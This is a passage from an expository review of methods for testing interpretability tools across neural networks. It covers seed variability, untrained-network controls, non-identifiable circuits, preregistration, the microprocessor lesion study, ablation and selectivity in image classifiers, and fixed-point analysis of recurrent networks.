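Training a network from several random seeds can still show which findings recur across training runs, which a single network can't. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) examined nine seeds at each of four sizes of the language model Pythia. Trott looked for attention heads, the parts of a transformer that draw information from other positions, that attend to the immediately preceding word fragment. These heads appeared at about the same point in training in every seed, but often in different layers. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) found the same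 pattern in the smallest Pythia model for heads involved in working out the meaning of ambiguous words.

A tool that reports a layer number could therefore give a different answer for every seed and be right each time. A tool should be judged by whether its explanation holds for the network it describes, and a separate test can check which parts of the explanation also hold for other seeds. Trott suggests comparing networks by what a component does, where it is, when it develops, how it connects to other components and what its weights look like.

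Models trained on the same data from different seeds can learn different rules. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) trained a set of models to classify strings of parentheses. The training data fitted two rules equally well, one that counts parentheses and one that checks whether they nest properly. Which rule a model learned depended partly on its seed, its depth and a training setting called weight decay. The study looked for internal signs of the rule that would predict how a model treats new kinds of string. In one setting, ablations left the models' behaviour on those strings unchanged, so a feature can predict behaviour across a set of networks without causing it in any of them.

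### From a table to a property

The tests on the 60 networks show that the tool fails on one recurrent architecture. The researcher can't conclude from this that it fails on networks with loops in general, because this architecture probably differs from the other two in several ways. It might also have sigmoid units where they have ReLU units, or read the image one row at a time.

Some of these differences will match the tool's results by chance. Suppose a property has nothing to do with the tool, and each architecture is equally likely to have or lack it. The chance that the two architectures where the tool worked both have the property and the one where it failed lacks it is 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2, or one in eight. A researcher who checks 20 such properties should expect two or three to match. With ten architectures, the chance for each property drops to one in 1,024.

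Knowing what the tool assumes helps narrow the list of candidate rules. If its method requires signals to pass through the network only once, loops were a likely cause of failure even before testing. The next step is to write down the rule and use it to predict the outcome on an architecture that was not used to form it. The best architecture to leave out is one for which the candidate rules give different predictions, such as a recurrent network with ReLU units. The tool should fail on this network if loops cause the failures and succeed if sigmoid units do. A perceptron with sigmoid units would also test these two rules, with the predictions reversed.

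*First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (2026) fitted a formula for how long a network takes to go from memorising its training examples to handling new ones. The formula was fitted in one training configuration and then applied to a multilayer perceptron, where the average error rose by only 1.2 percentage points. The more accurate version of the formula still needed a measurement from each new training run, so its predictions weren't made entirely in advance.

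Leaving a network out of an average is a weaker check than using the other networks to predict its result. *Before Attention Sinks Form* (2026) recalculated a pooled effect repeatedly, omitting a different language model each time. The effect stayed positive for the shortest-range prediction, so it didn't depend on any one model. According to the paper, this doesn't mean that every model shows a strong effect. In the 60-network example, leaving out the recurrent networks raises the success rate to 100 per cent. The tool's failures on those networks become visible only when someone uses that rate to predict their results.

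### Networks that have learned nothing

A tool's success on trained networks means little if it gives equally convincing results when there is nothing to find. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and ran a standard analysis. The analysis flagged places in the scan that seemed to respond to the photographs. It had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some were bound to pass by chance.

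*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies the name to any case in which a full analysis of a system without the relevant mechanism still produces an explanation. It collects reports of this from attribution maps, sparse autoencoders, circuit discovery and other tools. As a remedy, it proposes running the same analysis on B untrained copies of the network and comparing the scores:

p = (1 + number of untrained copies that score at least as high as the trained network) / (B + 1)

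With 20 copies, the smallest possible p is 1/21, or 0.048, which is just enough for the usual 5 per cent threshold.

The paper tries this on probes, simple models trained to read some property from a network's activations. Probes on every layer of the language model BERT distinguished positive film reviews from negative ones far better than guessing, but none of the layers differed significantly from those of 100 copies with random weights. For parts of speech, such as noun or verb, only the middle layers differed significantly. The other layers may still contain this information, because much of it is already present in the input word vectors and survives a pass through random layers.

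A third experiment kept the trained input vectors of Pythia-160m and randomised only the layers after them. A probe for the latitude and longitude of named places explained about 45 per cent of the variance from the input vectors alone, and about 38 per cent after the random layers. By the end of the network, the probe did significantly better with the trained layers than with the random ones. The trained layers had therefore added something, but much of the location information was already in the input vectors. Randomising every weight would instead have tested whether training had contributed anything at all.

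*Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that many claimed advances in interpretability lack an adequate comparison with simple baselines such as random activations. Passing this comparison is a minimal requirement, as acknowledged in the dead-salmon paper. It shows that a tool responds to something the network learned, but not that the tool describes it correctly.

### Explanations as estimates

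The paper argues more broadly that an explanation of a network is a statistical inference. A researcher draws it from a limited number of inputs and interventions, much as a medical trial estimates a drug's effect from a limited number of patients. The researcher should therefore report a measure of the explanation's uncertainty and test it against specific alternatives.

To make this precise, the researcher chooses a set of questions about the network, a set of permitted explanations and a measure of error, D. The questions can include interventions, such as what the output would be if a certain unit were set to zero. An explanation e then has the average error:

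L(e) = average over the questions q of D(network's answer to q, answer predicted by e)

The best explanation is the one with the lowest L, but it can still mislead in four ways. The estimate may be poor because the researcher used too few inputs or seeds. Even the best permitted explanation may fit badly. Several incompatible explanations may fit equally well. Or the researcher may have measured the wrong thing, such as whether a probe can read a concept from the activations when the claim is that the network computes that concept. More data helps with a poor estimate, and untrained controls help with much of the problem of measuring the wrong thing. Neither solves the problem of incompatible explanations fitting equally well, which statisticians call non-identifiability.

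The paper gives a very small example. An input X is 0 or 1, two units A and B each copy it, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. With everything else set to zero, A alone reproduces the network's behaviour, and so does B alone. The two circuits are the same size and play identical roles, so preferring the smallest one doesn't decide between them. Interventions rule out both. If a researcher sets A to 1 when X is 0, the network outputs 1, but the explanation that includes only B predicts 0. Setting B to 1 instead rules out the explanation that includes only A. Only the circuit with both units predicts every output correctly. But in a large network, nobody knows beforehand which interventions will separate the candidates.

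Méloux and colleagues found many perfect explanations of one small XOR network, and they also tested XOR networks of different sizes. As the two hidden layers grew from two units each to five, the median number of valid circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of ways to place a known algorithm in the network rose from 8 to 3,700. None of the networks had exactly one circuit interpretation.

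Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists accept a similar situation, since two formulations of classical mechanics posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions. Someone who holds that a network runs one particular algorithm can't accept this, and the dead-salmon paper argues that they need evidence that singles out that algorithm. A table of tool tests should therefore list, with each success, the rival explanations that the experiment excluded.

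A tool's results can also be unstable. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) repeatedly resampled the inputs they used to extract circuits from three language models. On average, two circuits for the same model and task shared only 56 per cent of the connections that appeared in either. The low overlap could mean that many circuits are equally valid, or it could come from noise that more inputs or a better method would reduce. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average overlap exceeds 80 per cent.

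### Deciding before looking

Lindsay calls for researchers to plan tests in advance and report them all, to counter the "file drawer problem", the tendency for failed analyses to go unpublished. She suggests preregistration, which means putting the plan on record before collecting the results. Suppose 20 groups each test a different useless tool, and each tool has a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. If only the group with the lucky result publishes, readers will see the one pass and none of the failures.

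The plan also has to cover small details of the analysis. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, extracted circuits from two versions of a transformer that predicts steps in proofs. The ten highest-scoring attention heads overlapped strongly between the versions when a fixed rule broke ties in score, but the overlap fell sharply when ties were broken at random. A researcher who chose the tie-breaking rule after seeing these results could have reported either one.

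*Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) set out a specific plan before examining the held-out data for each language model. The plan listed the layers to test and six predictions, with a numerical pass mark for each prediction. The paper reported every result, including the misses. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), predictions made before any model had run were badly wrong. Capitalising words was a control task with a predicted score of at most 0.05, but the average across six models was 0.47. Without the written prediction, it would have been easy to present that score as another success.

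Some tests produce no usable result because the intervention didn't work. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026) has a separate label for predictions it couldn't score for such reasons, and never counts them as passes or failures. It also trained three more seeds and left them unexamined for a later replication. Tests of analysis tools would benefit from both practices.

Preregistration doesn't help if the planned comparison is the wrong one. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026) reports that two of its numbers were "correct answers to the wrong question". Repeating the analysis would have reproduced both numbers exactly. Outside readers noticed the mistakes in a late draft.

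### Two objections

Researchers don't sample architectures at random, and they have no agreed list to sample from. Trott notes that the available models were built to serve particular research or commercial interests, so they don't represent all possible models. On this view, even the 63 per cent bound is too optimistic, because it assumes random sampling. Trott replies that generalising is still important despite the difficulty, and that researchers can start with narrow groups, such as the seeds and sizes of one model family. In *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, Sanchez and Yu (2026) ask anyone who doesn't sample at random to describe the target population and explain how the chosen examples represent it. They also want methods tested on at least dozens of varied tasks to establish where each one applies.

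The objection is decisive against percentages such as "this tool works on 90 per cent of architectures". It has less force against a rule about networks with property P, because a single network with P on which the tool consistently fails refutes the rule, however the researcher chose that network. Deliberately picking difficult cases is a better way to test such a rule than sampling at random, but even if the rule survives, these tests do not provide a failure rate.

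The other objection is that success on small networks may not carry over to large ones. Some evidence for this comes from the resampling study, where circuits were less stable in the two versions of Llama-3.2-1B than in the smaller GPT-2. Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects the problem of many valid explanations to disappear at larger scales has to show why. Anyone who expects a tool to keep succeeding at those scales also has to show why.

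Researchers can treat size as one more property in the table. Trott's results suggest that some changes with size are regular. In larger Pythia models, the heads that attend to the preceding word fragment developed earlier and attended to it more strongly. If a tool succeeds on models with 14, 70 and 160 million parameters, a researcher can predict that it will succeed at 410 million and then check. A prediction for a model a thousand times larger would rest on the same three results, but far more could change between those sizes.

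## Lesions and tuning curves on a microprocessor and on image classifiers

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) is the best-known test of neuroscience's tools on an artificial system. Jonas and Kording applied lesions, tuning curves and several other tools to a single simulated computer chip, not a neural network. Engineers understand this chip completely, so Jonas and Kording could compare each tool's results with how the chip works.

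The chip was the MOS 6502, which powered the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console. An earlier project had photographed the silicon through a microscope and traced how its 3,510 transistors connect. A simulator based on this wiring diagram runs the original games and shows the state of every transistor at every moment.

The chip reads an instruction from memory, decodes it and switches on the parts that carry it out. To add two numbers, for instance, it sends the contents of two small stores, called registers, to an arithmetic unit. That unit is made of one-bit adders, which are built from logic gates of a few transistors each. A tool that worked well on the chip would lead a researcher towards this description.

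Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours. The simulator was too slow for anyone to play them and had no joystick, so each behaviour was only the first ten seconds of the game.

### Removing one transistor at a time

To lesion a transistor, Jonas and Kording forced it to stay on permanently and checked whether the chip still drew the first frame of each game. They did this for every transistor. 1,560 lesions stopped all three games, 200 stopped two, 186 stopped only one, and 1,565 had no effect. (These published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors.)

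Lesions to 186 transistors each stopped only one of the three games. A lesion that stops only Donkey Kong does not show that the transistor is specific to that game. The transistors carry out simple operations such as addition, and a game fails if it needs the damaged operation before its first frame. If a transistor were specific to Donkey Kong, every other program would run without it. Jonas and Kording thought this unlikely, although they based that on their knowledge of the circuits and not on a test with a fourth game.

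The lesions correctly identified which transistors each game needed, but a part needed for a behaviour is not necessarily specialised for it. The choice of behaviours also made the results harder to interpret, because starting any game involves many operations at once. Jonas and Kording suggest that lesions would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single mathematical operation.

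### Tuning to brightness, and other false leads

Researchers still usually establish what a neuron represents by relating its activity to a stimulus, as Lässig (2026) notes in *Reading a neuron's tuning from its correlations with other neurons*. To do this for the chip, Jonas and Kording counted each time a transistor switched on as a spike, the electrical pulse of a neuron. They plotted each transistor's spike rate during Space Invaders against the brightness of the most recently displayed pixel.

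A few transistors had strong tuning curves, and some of these curves had a single clean peak, as if the transistor were selective for one brightness. Jonas and Kording knew that none of the five transistors they displayed was directly related to the pixel's brightness. The tuning probably arose because both the chip's activity and the picture differ between stages of the game.

They also tried other common tools. One sorts transistors into types by their wiring. Granger causality tests whether one signal's past helps predict another signal. Non-negative matrix factorisation approximates the activity of all the transistors as a sum of a few patterns.

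| Tool | What it suggested | How the chip works |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting by wiring | Several types of transistor | All the transistors are physically alike, though some groups matched real roles |
| Correlations among 64 transistors | Pairs that look almost independent within a coordinated group | The interactions are simple, and the statistics do not show what they compute |
| Average activity of a region | Regional rhythms resembling those in brains | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
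| Granger causality | No influence of the accumulator, which holds results, on the registers in Pitfall | The accumulator does influence the registers |
| Matrix factorisation | Patterns that follow the clock and the read–write signal | Both signals are real but reveal little about how the chip processes information |

Granger causality came closest to a definite account of the chip's organisation. It correctly indicated that the registers influence the accumulator, but it also gave an incorrect result, and someone without the wiring diagram couldn't have told which was which. The other tools mostly found real structure at the wrong level. For example, a researcher could learn that the chip has a clock without learning that it contains adders.

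### Is a chip a fair test?

The study tested many tools on one system, so it fills a single column of Lindsay's grid. It can show that a tool fails on this chip, but not where the tool would work. The lesion study might have failed because of the chip's design, the three games, the method of disabling transistors or the tool itself. Telling these explanations apart requires testing the tools on other systems.

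Jonas and Kording see little reason to assume that the tools would be more meaningful on a brain than on a chip, despite the obvious objection that the two are too different for the chip results to matter. They accept many of the differences. A typical neuron has far more inputs than a transistor, brains do much more in parallel, and a small team designed the chip whereas evolution produced the brain. But they point out that brains also have modules that can change their inputs and outputs, and rhythms that may act as clocks.

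This reply is a good argument for caution, but it doesn't show that the tools fail on brains. A tool may depend on a property that brains have and chips lack. On the chip, for example, 44 per cent of single-transistor lesions stopped all three games. In brains and many trained networks, redundancy may instead leave too little visible damage. Researchers tested lesions and tuning curves most thoroughly on image classifiers, which are trained networks of the kind Lindsay prefers to a chip.

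### Selective units and the damage from removing them

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, asked whether the units with the clearest tuning are the ones a classifier needs most. They measured a unit's class selectivity, which compares its average activation for its favourite class, m₁, with its average for all other classes, m₂:

selectivity = (m₁ − m₂) / (m₁ + m₂)

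A unit that averages 3 for cats and 1 for everything else has a selectivity of 2/4, or 0.5. Selectivity is 1 for a unit that responds to only one class and 0 for a unit that responds equally to all classes.

Morcos and colleagues tested three networks: a multilayer perceptron trained on handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 (a set of small photographs in ten classes), and a 50-layer convolutional network trained on ImageNet. In the convolutional networks, a "unit" was a feature map, meaning all the places where the network applies the same small set of weights. They set each unit to zero and measured how much the network's error on new images increased.

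In the digit network, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was only 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. Nearly all of this negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed none. In the ImageNet network, removing selective units did no more damage than removing others. The results were similar when Morcos and colleagues replaced selectivity with mutual information, which also picks out units that carry information about several classes.

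Tuning therefore predicted damage poorly in all three networks, but the size and sign of the correlation depended on the network and the layer. Damage also depended on the value that replaced a unit's activation. In the CIFAR-10 networks, setting units to their average activation did more damage than setting them to zero. This may be because ReLU units often output zero on real images but rarely their average.

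Lesions were more informative about whole networks. Morcos and colleagues trained 192 networks on CIFAR-10 with 96 combinations of training settings, then removed more and more units from each. Networks that tolerated this damage better tended to be more accurate on new images (rank correlation 0.914). Lesions could help predict which training settings would produce an accurate network, even though a unit's selectivity did not predict its importance.

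### What the average leaves out

A few months later, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, argued that most of the damage had not shown up in average accuracy. One of their networks was AlexNet, an early convolutional classifier, trained to sort photographs of places into 365 classes. One unit responded strongly to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and by 15 for bedrooms.

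The two results are compatible because each class makes up only 1/365 of the average. The losses for youth hostels and bedrooms together lower overall accuracy by (23 + 15)/365, or about 0.1 points. Some other classes gained slightly, which offsets part of the losses in the average.

Zhou and colleagues confirmed that removing selective units reduced overall accuracy less than removing other units. But in the class most affected by each removal, accuracy fell more when the unit was more selective. The dispute therefore stems partly from the choice of measure. Selectivity is a poor guide to how much a unit contributes to average accuracy, but it can help predict which classes the network will classify less accurately without that unit.

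The drop in accuracy for the worst-affected class is an imperfect measure because some class will always do worst, and with 200 test images per class for places and only 50 for ImageNet, chance alone can produce a noticeable drop. A comparison with random directions helps to rule out chance. Zhou and colleagues rotated the activations, removed one of the new axes at a time and again took the largest drop. Removing units did more damage to particular classes than removing these random directions.

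They also ran a test close to the one Lindsay later proposed. They trained five copies of AlexNet from different seeds and used three to learn how a unit's tuning relates to the class that lesioning the unit damages most. They then predicted the most damaged class for units in the other two. Predictions based on class selectivity were right for 38 per cent of units, compared with about 0.3 per cent expected from picking one of the 365 classes at random. New lesions therefore often confirmed the tool's explanations, at least for other seeds of the same architecture and training task.

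The training method mattered too. Batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training, reduced the damage to particular classes. So did dropout, which switches off random units during training to discourage the network from relying on any one of them. A researcher might therefore find many specialised units in one network and far fewer in another with the same architecture.

Removing several units at once gave a clearer result. Removing the five units that mattered most to a class lowered its accuracy by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing the same number of random units had almost no effect.

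### Training networks with less selectivity

None of these lesions can show whether a classifier has to develop selective units in the first place. A lesion removes a unit from a network that learned to work with it. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, therefore changed the training objective:

loss = classification error − α × average selectivity

Training minimises the loss, so a positive α rewards selective units and a negative α penalises them. Leavitt and Morcos averaged selectivity within each layer before averaging across layers, and left out the output layer, which has to be selective. They trained networks with 20 different seeds for every setting.

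In ResNet18, a convolutional network trained on a small version of ImageNet, lowering average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 raised accuracy from 51.6 to 53.6 per cent. Lowering it to 0.12 returned accuracy to about its original level, and accuracy fell increasingly as selectivity dropped below 0.10. In ResNet20, trained on CIFAR-10, cutting selectivity by a factor of 2.5 had no effect on accuracy, and cutting it by a factor of about 20 lowered accuracy by about 2 points. A third network, similar to VGG16 and also trained on CIFAR-10, lost about 1 point when selectivity fell by a factor of ten.

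Raising selectivity was harmful in all three architectures. In ResNet18, even the smallest increase Leavitt and Morcos tried lowered accuracy, and the largest reduced it to about 25 per cent. They checked whether this was because units had stopped responding to most images, but most units were still active for at least 80 per cent of images.

A network could avoid the penalty by moving selectivity from single units to mixtures of units, much as network B in the earlier example stored its inputs in mixtures. To check this, Leavitt and Morcos searched each layer for the weighted sum of units with the highest selectivity. This maximum selectivity also fell as the penalty grew stronger, so the networks had not simply moved their selectivity into mixtures. However, it hardly changed in the last two convolutional layers, which still contained highly selective mixtures. This isn't surprising, since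 those layers are so close to the output.

The experiment shows that these classifiers don't need as much single-unit selectivity as they normally develop. Training with the penalty produces a different network, so the result doesn't rule out that an ordinary classifier uses its selective units. AlexNet can depend on its bed unit to recognise bedrooms even if another network could learn to recognise them without one. The lesion is therefore the more relevant test for explaining a particular network, while the training experiment is more relevant to whether selectivity is a general principle of how such networks work.

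Other studies that Leavitt and Morcos review also disagree. Amjad and colleagues found a benefit from selectivity when they removed many units together but not when they removed units one at a time, perhaps because several units did the same job. Ukita found that removing units tuned to edge orientation damaged convolutional networks more than removing less tuned units. Edge orientation is a property of the image, not a class, so a result about class selectivity may not apply to other kinds of tuning.

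### Lesions in newer image models

These convolutional networks are now old. Many recent image models are vision transformers, which cut a picture into patches and process them as a sequence. Hybrid models combine attention with Mamba layers, which move through the sequence while updating a running summary of it.

In *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, Kousar and Zia (2026) tested what a lesion measures in such models. They removed whole blocks, each a group of units that performs one attention or Mamba step, by replacing each block's output with its average. This removes the block's information but also shifts the activations passed to the next layer, and any shift of that size might have caused the same errors.

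They therefore compared each lesion with a control that had the same size but scrambled content. If a lesion changes three activations by 3, −1 and 0, the control might change them by 0, 3 and −1 instead. For each block, C is the accuracy after the scrambled change minus the accuracy after the real lesion, and d is the accuracy lost to the real lesion. Leaving out a correction for sampling noise, they summarised a network as:

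content share = √(sum of C² / sum of d²)

The share is 0 if the scrambled changes do exactly as much damage as the real lesions in every block. The tests ran three sizes of the hybrid model MambaVision and two attention-only models on 50,000 ImageNet photographs.

| Network | Average damage per block | Content share |
|---|---|---|
| MambaVision-T | 0.34 points | 0.20 |
| MambaVision-S | 0.21 points | 0.42 |
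| MambaVision-B | 0.11 points | 0.25 |
| Swin-T (attention only) | 1.66 points | 0.24 |
| DeiT-Small (attention only) | 2.10 points | 0.91 |

In MambaVision-T, ranking blocks by damage would mostly rank how sensitive different places in the network are to any disturbance. A change of about the same relative size did 0.58 points of damage at one attention block and 0.08 at one Mamba block. In DeiT-Small, the content of the change mattered far more. But C² is large whenever the two kinds of damage differ, even if the scrambled change does more. In DeiT-Small's first layer, the scrambled change did 10.1 points of damage and the real lesion only 1.4. That layer adds far more to the sum than any layer where the real lesion was worse, so the share of 0.91 doesn't measure how much useful information the lesions removed.

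The result can also depend on the measure. Kousar and Zia found that lesioning one attention block in MambaVision-T reduced accuracy more than a scrambled control did, which suggested that the block carried important content. But the control caused the larger drop in the probability the model gave to the correct class. The lesion and the control had almost the same effect on the correct class's rank among the 1,000 classes, which suggests that the difference in probability was mainly a difference in confidence.

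Removing blocks one at a time also missed their combined effect. Removing all six Mamba blocks from MambaVision-T lowered accuracy by 3.9 points, 3.7 times the sum of the separate losses. Removing all six attention blocks lowered it by 20.6 points, 7.0 times the sum. Scrambled changes to the same groups compounded much less, even when Kousar and Zia scrambled all the blocks in a stage in the same way so that their changes still reinforced one another. The attention blocks always come after the Mamba blocks within a stage, so the experiment can't show whether removing them does more damage because of their type or their position.

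Work on groups of neurons in vision transformers has found clearer specialisation. *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers* (2025) traced the neurons that contributed most to each decision and found that, at most layers, certain neurons came up much more often for images of a particular class. *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025) removed groups of connected neurons linked to a visual concept from three kinds of vision transformer. Accuracy fell by 33.85 points on average, compared with 0.81 when the same number of random neurons was removed. It measured accuracy instead of the drop in output scores, which it had used for earlier networks, because transformers rescale their activations in a way that can hide a change in the scores even when the decision changes.

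### Tuning in newer image models

Mohan, Naganoor and colleagues (2026), in *IRIS*, measured how vision transformers respond to striped patterns at 36 orientations, a standard test of neurons in the visual cortex. They compared models trained in five ways, including naming objects, matching images to captions and filling in hidden patches. In most models, patterns with similar orientations produced similar activations in the early or middle layers, and this relationship weakened in later layers. In the models trained to fill in hidden patches, the relationship was still strengthening at the last layer.

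Changing a model's size made little difference in four of the five families, so Mohan and colleagues conclude that the training method matters most. But the families also differed in their training data, which the researchers could control for only among models that match images to captions. Tuning alone doesn't show that a network uses what its units respond to, as the chip's brightness curves illustrate.

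Model size had a larger effect in a study of neurons that recur in separately trained models. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) paired neurons from two models when each was the other's closest match in activity. They studied vision models with up to 5 billion parameters and language models with up to 30 billion. The number of shared neurons grew roughly as the total number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. With a power of 0.6, ten times as many neurons would give about four times as many shared ones, so the shared fraction would fall by more than half. Untrained controls produced few matches and no consistent growth.

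The shared neurons became more selective in larger models, while the rest did not. For the vision models, this finding depends partly on another AI model, GPT-5.4, which assessed whether the 20 images that activated each neuron most had a single feature in common.

Dravid and colleagues also lesioned the language model Pythia-160M by setting its shared neurons, 2,672 of 36,864, to zero. This worsened its predictions much more than zeroing the same number of other neurons in the same layers. This is evidence that the shared neurons matter in that model, but they are also more selective than the others, so the lesion can't show which property predicts importance. It also doesn't show whether removing shared neurons from one of the large vision models would do similar damage, or which image classes would be affected.

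## Fixed points and activity geometry in thousands of recurrent networks

Some tools describe how the activity of all the units in a network changes together, whereas a lesion or a tuning curve describes one part at a time. These tools suit recurrent networks, where each step depends on the one before. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues, 2019) applied two kinds to thousands of networks. Fixed-point analysis is a search for states in which a network's activity stops changing. Similarity measures compare the geometry of two networks' activity, which is the shape that each network's responses to the same inputs form in activation space.

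The networks had four architectures. In a vanilla recurrent network, the units compute their new activations directly from the current input and the previous activations. The other three, the UGRNN, GRU and LSTM, add gates that control how much of the old state the network keeps. Maheswaranathan and colleagues combined each architecture with two activation functions (ReLU and tanh, an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1), three sizes (64, 128 and 256 units) and four strengths of regularisation, a penalty on large weights. With 30 seeds for each of the 96 configurations (4 × 2 × 3 × 4), there were 2,880 networks per task.

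The networks were trained on three tasks from neuroscience. In three-bit memory, each of three inputs occasionally sends a pulse of +1 or −1, and the network has to keep outputting the value of the latest pulse from each. In sine wave generation, a constant input sets the frequency of the wave the network should produce. In context-dependent integration, the network receives two noisy streams of numbers and a separate cue indicating which one to add up. It has to keep a running total of that stream and ignore the other.

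### How a network can hold one bit

With h for a recurrent network's state and x for its input, one step is:

hₜ = F(hₜ₋₁, xₜ)

A fixed point h* is a state that this rule leaves unchanged while the input stays constant, so that h* = F(h*, x*). A single tanh unit is enough to show what fixed points can do. Suppose its rule is:

hₜ = tanh(2hₜ₋₁ + 3xₜ)

With no input, this unit has fixed points at −0.96, 0 and 0.96. If it starts at −0.96 and receives a pulse of +1, its activation jumps to 0.80, then rises to 0.92 and settles at 0.96. It stays there until a pulse of −1 sends it back, so the unit stores the sign of the last pulse.

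Near a fixed point, a linear rule approximates the network's behaviour:

hₜ ≈ h* + J(hₜ₋₁ − h*)

The Jacobian, J, is a table of how much a small change in each unit's current activation changes each unit's next activation. For the single unit, J is one number. At the fixed point 0.96, J is about 0.17, so a small disturbance shrinks to about a sixth of its size at each step and the fixed point is stable. At the fixed point 0, J is 2, so a small disturbance doubles at each step and the fixed point is unstable.

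In a large network, a computer has to search for the fixed points. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) gives the quantity that the search minimises:

q(h) = ½‖F(h, x) − h‖²

This is zero at an exact fixed point. Maheswaranathan and colleagues also counted states that change very slowly compared with the task.

### From fixed points to a graph

Three bits have eight combinations, and a typical network trained on the memory task had eight stable fixed points, arranged roughly like the corners of a cube. Unstable fixed points lay between them and steered the activity towards one corner or another.

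To compare networks, Maheswaranathan and colleagues turned this structure into a graph. They started each network 100 times from states close to each fixed point and recorded which fixed point it moved to. The graph's nodes are the fixed points, and its connections are the probabilities of moving between them. The graph of the one-unit network above has three nodes. Each stable node leads only to itself, and the middle node leads to each stable node about half the time. If the middle node in another network led to the upper one 60 per cent of the time and to the lower one 40 per cent, the distance between the two graphs would be √(0.1² + 0.1²), or about 0.14.

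This comparison requires knowing which node in one graph corresponds to which in the other. The researchers matched nodes by the output the network produced at each, which works only if both networks have the same number of fixed points. They therefore dropped networks with an unusual number of fixed points, which made up less than 10 per cent of the population. The dropped networks may be the ones that solved the task differently, so the results below apply only to the rest.

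Their main measure of geometry was singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA). It takes the activations of two networks given the same inputs and keeps only the directions that hold most of the variance in each network, typically about 95 per cent. It then finds the weighted sums of one network's activity that correlate most strongly with weighted sums of the other's. The score is the average of these correlations. Rotating or stretching a network's activity doesn't affect the correlations, so SVCCA would treat networks A and B from the earlier adding example as identical.

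### What the two tools found

The researchers mapped the networks, placing similar ones close together. In the maps made with the similarity measure SVCCA, networks clustered by architecture and by activation function on all three tasks. Another measure, CKA, also separated the architectures. The networks' fixed-point structure varied much less.

On the memory task, all the architectures had very similar graphs. On the sine wave task, each network had one fixed point for each input frequency, in the middle of the circular path that its activity followed. The linear approximation there described a slightly unstable oscillation at roughly the right frequency, with small but systematic differences between architectures and between activation functions. The maps of fixed-point structure showed no clusters by architecture or activation function. The researchers left out LSTMs with ReLU because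 they didn't train properly on this task. That removed one of the eight combinations of architecture and activation function, or 360 of the planned 2,880 networks.

The integration task produced the clearest exception. A running total can take any value, so a few separate fixed points can't store it. The networks had a line of approximate fixed points for each context, and the activity moved along the line as the total changed. In the maps of these lines, networks clustered by activation function but not strongly by architecture.

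The architectures also differed in how they stored the total. At each step, the linear approximation multiplies each of certain patterns of activity, called modes, by a fixed number, its eigenvalue. A mode with an eigenvalue of 1 preserves the total indefinitely, but one with an eigenvalue of 0.9 keeps only 4 per cent of it over the 30 steps of a trial. The vanilla networks used a single mode with an eigenvalue of 1, while the gated networks spread the total over many modes with eigenvalues near 1. The researchers checked this by removing modes from the linear approximation, starting with the smallest eigenvalues, and recalculating its response to an input of size 1. They regard the two arrangements as versions of one strategy, which is reasonable, but disabling one of these modes should do far more damage in a vanilla network than in a gated one.

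The contrast between the tools arises partly because they keep different amounts of detail. A graph of fixed points omits where the points are and how the activity moves between them, so it can vary in fewer ways than the activity itself. There are also only four architectures. Even if they were a random sample and agreed perfectly, the 95 per cent upper bound on the share of architectures that differ would be 53 per cent. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* therefore claims more than this evidence supports when it reports that networks trained on the same task "converge to dynamically equivalent solutions".

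### When untrained networks look more alike

Maheswaranathan and colleagues also fed the inputs of the integration task to vanilla networks with random weights. In their example, a trained tanh network's activity correlated more strongly with the activity of two untrained networks, one tanh and one ReLU, than with that of a trained ReLU network. Across many networks, trained and untrained ReLU networks were on average more like each other than like tanh networks.

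An untrained network can't keep the required total, but it still responds to its inputs, and its activation function shapes that response. SVCCA measured a real similarity in these networks, but a high score doesn't show that two networks compute the same thing.

Fixed points did better in a similar comparison. In *Single-unit activations confer inductive biases for emergent circuit solutions to cognitive tasks*, Tolmachev and Engel (2025) trained vanilla networks with ReLU, tanh or sigmoid activation functions. The paths of activity already differed between activation functions when the weights were random, and training increased the differences. But the arrangement of fixed points hardly differed until the networks had been trained.

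Another weakness of SVCCA is that it discards directions with little variance, which can be the ones that matter most. In *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks*, Qian and Pehlevan (2026) studied linear networks that receive a number and have to reproduce it after a delay. When large weights were penalized, the best solution kept the number in a single persistent pattern of activity. When activity was penalized, good solutions started with a weak signal and amplified it through a chain of patterns, so it became strong only around the time of the response.

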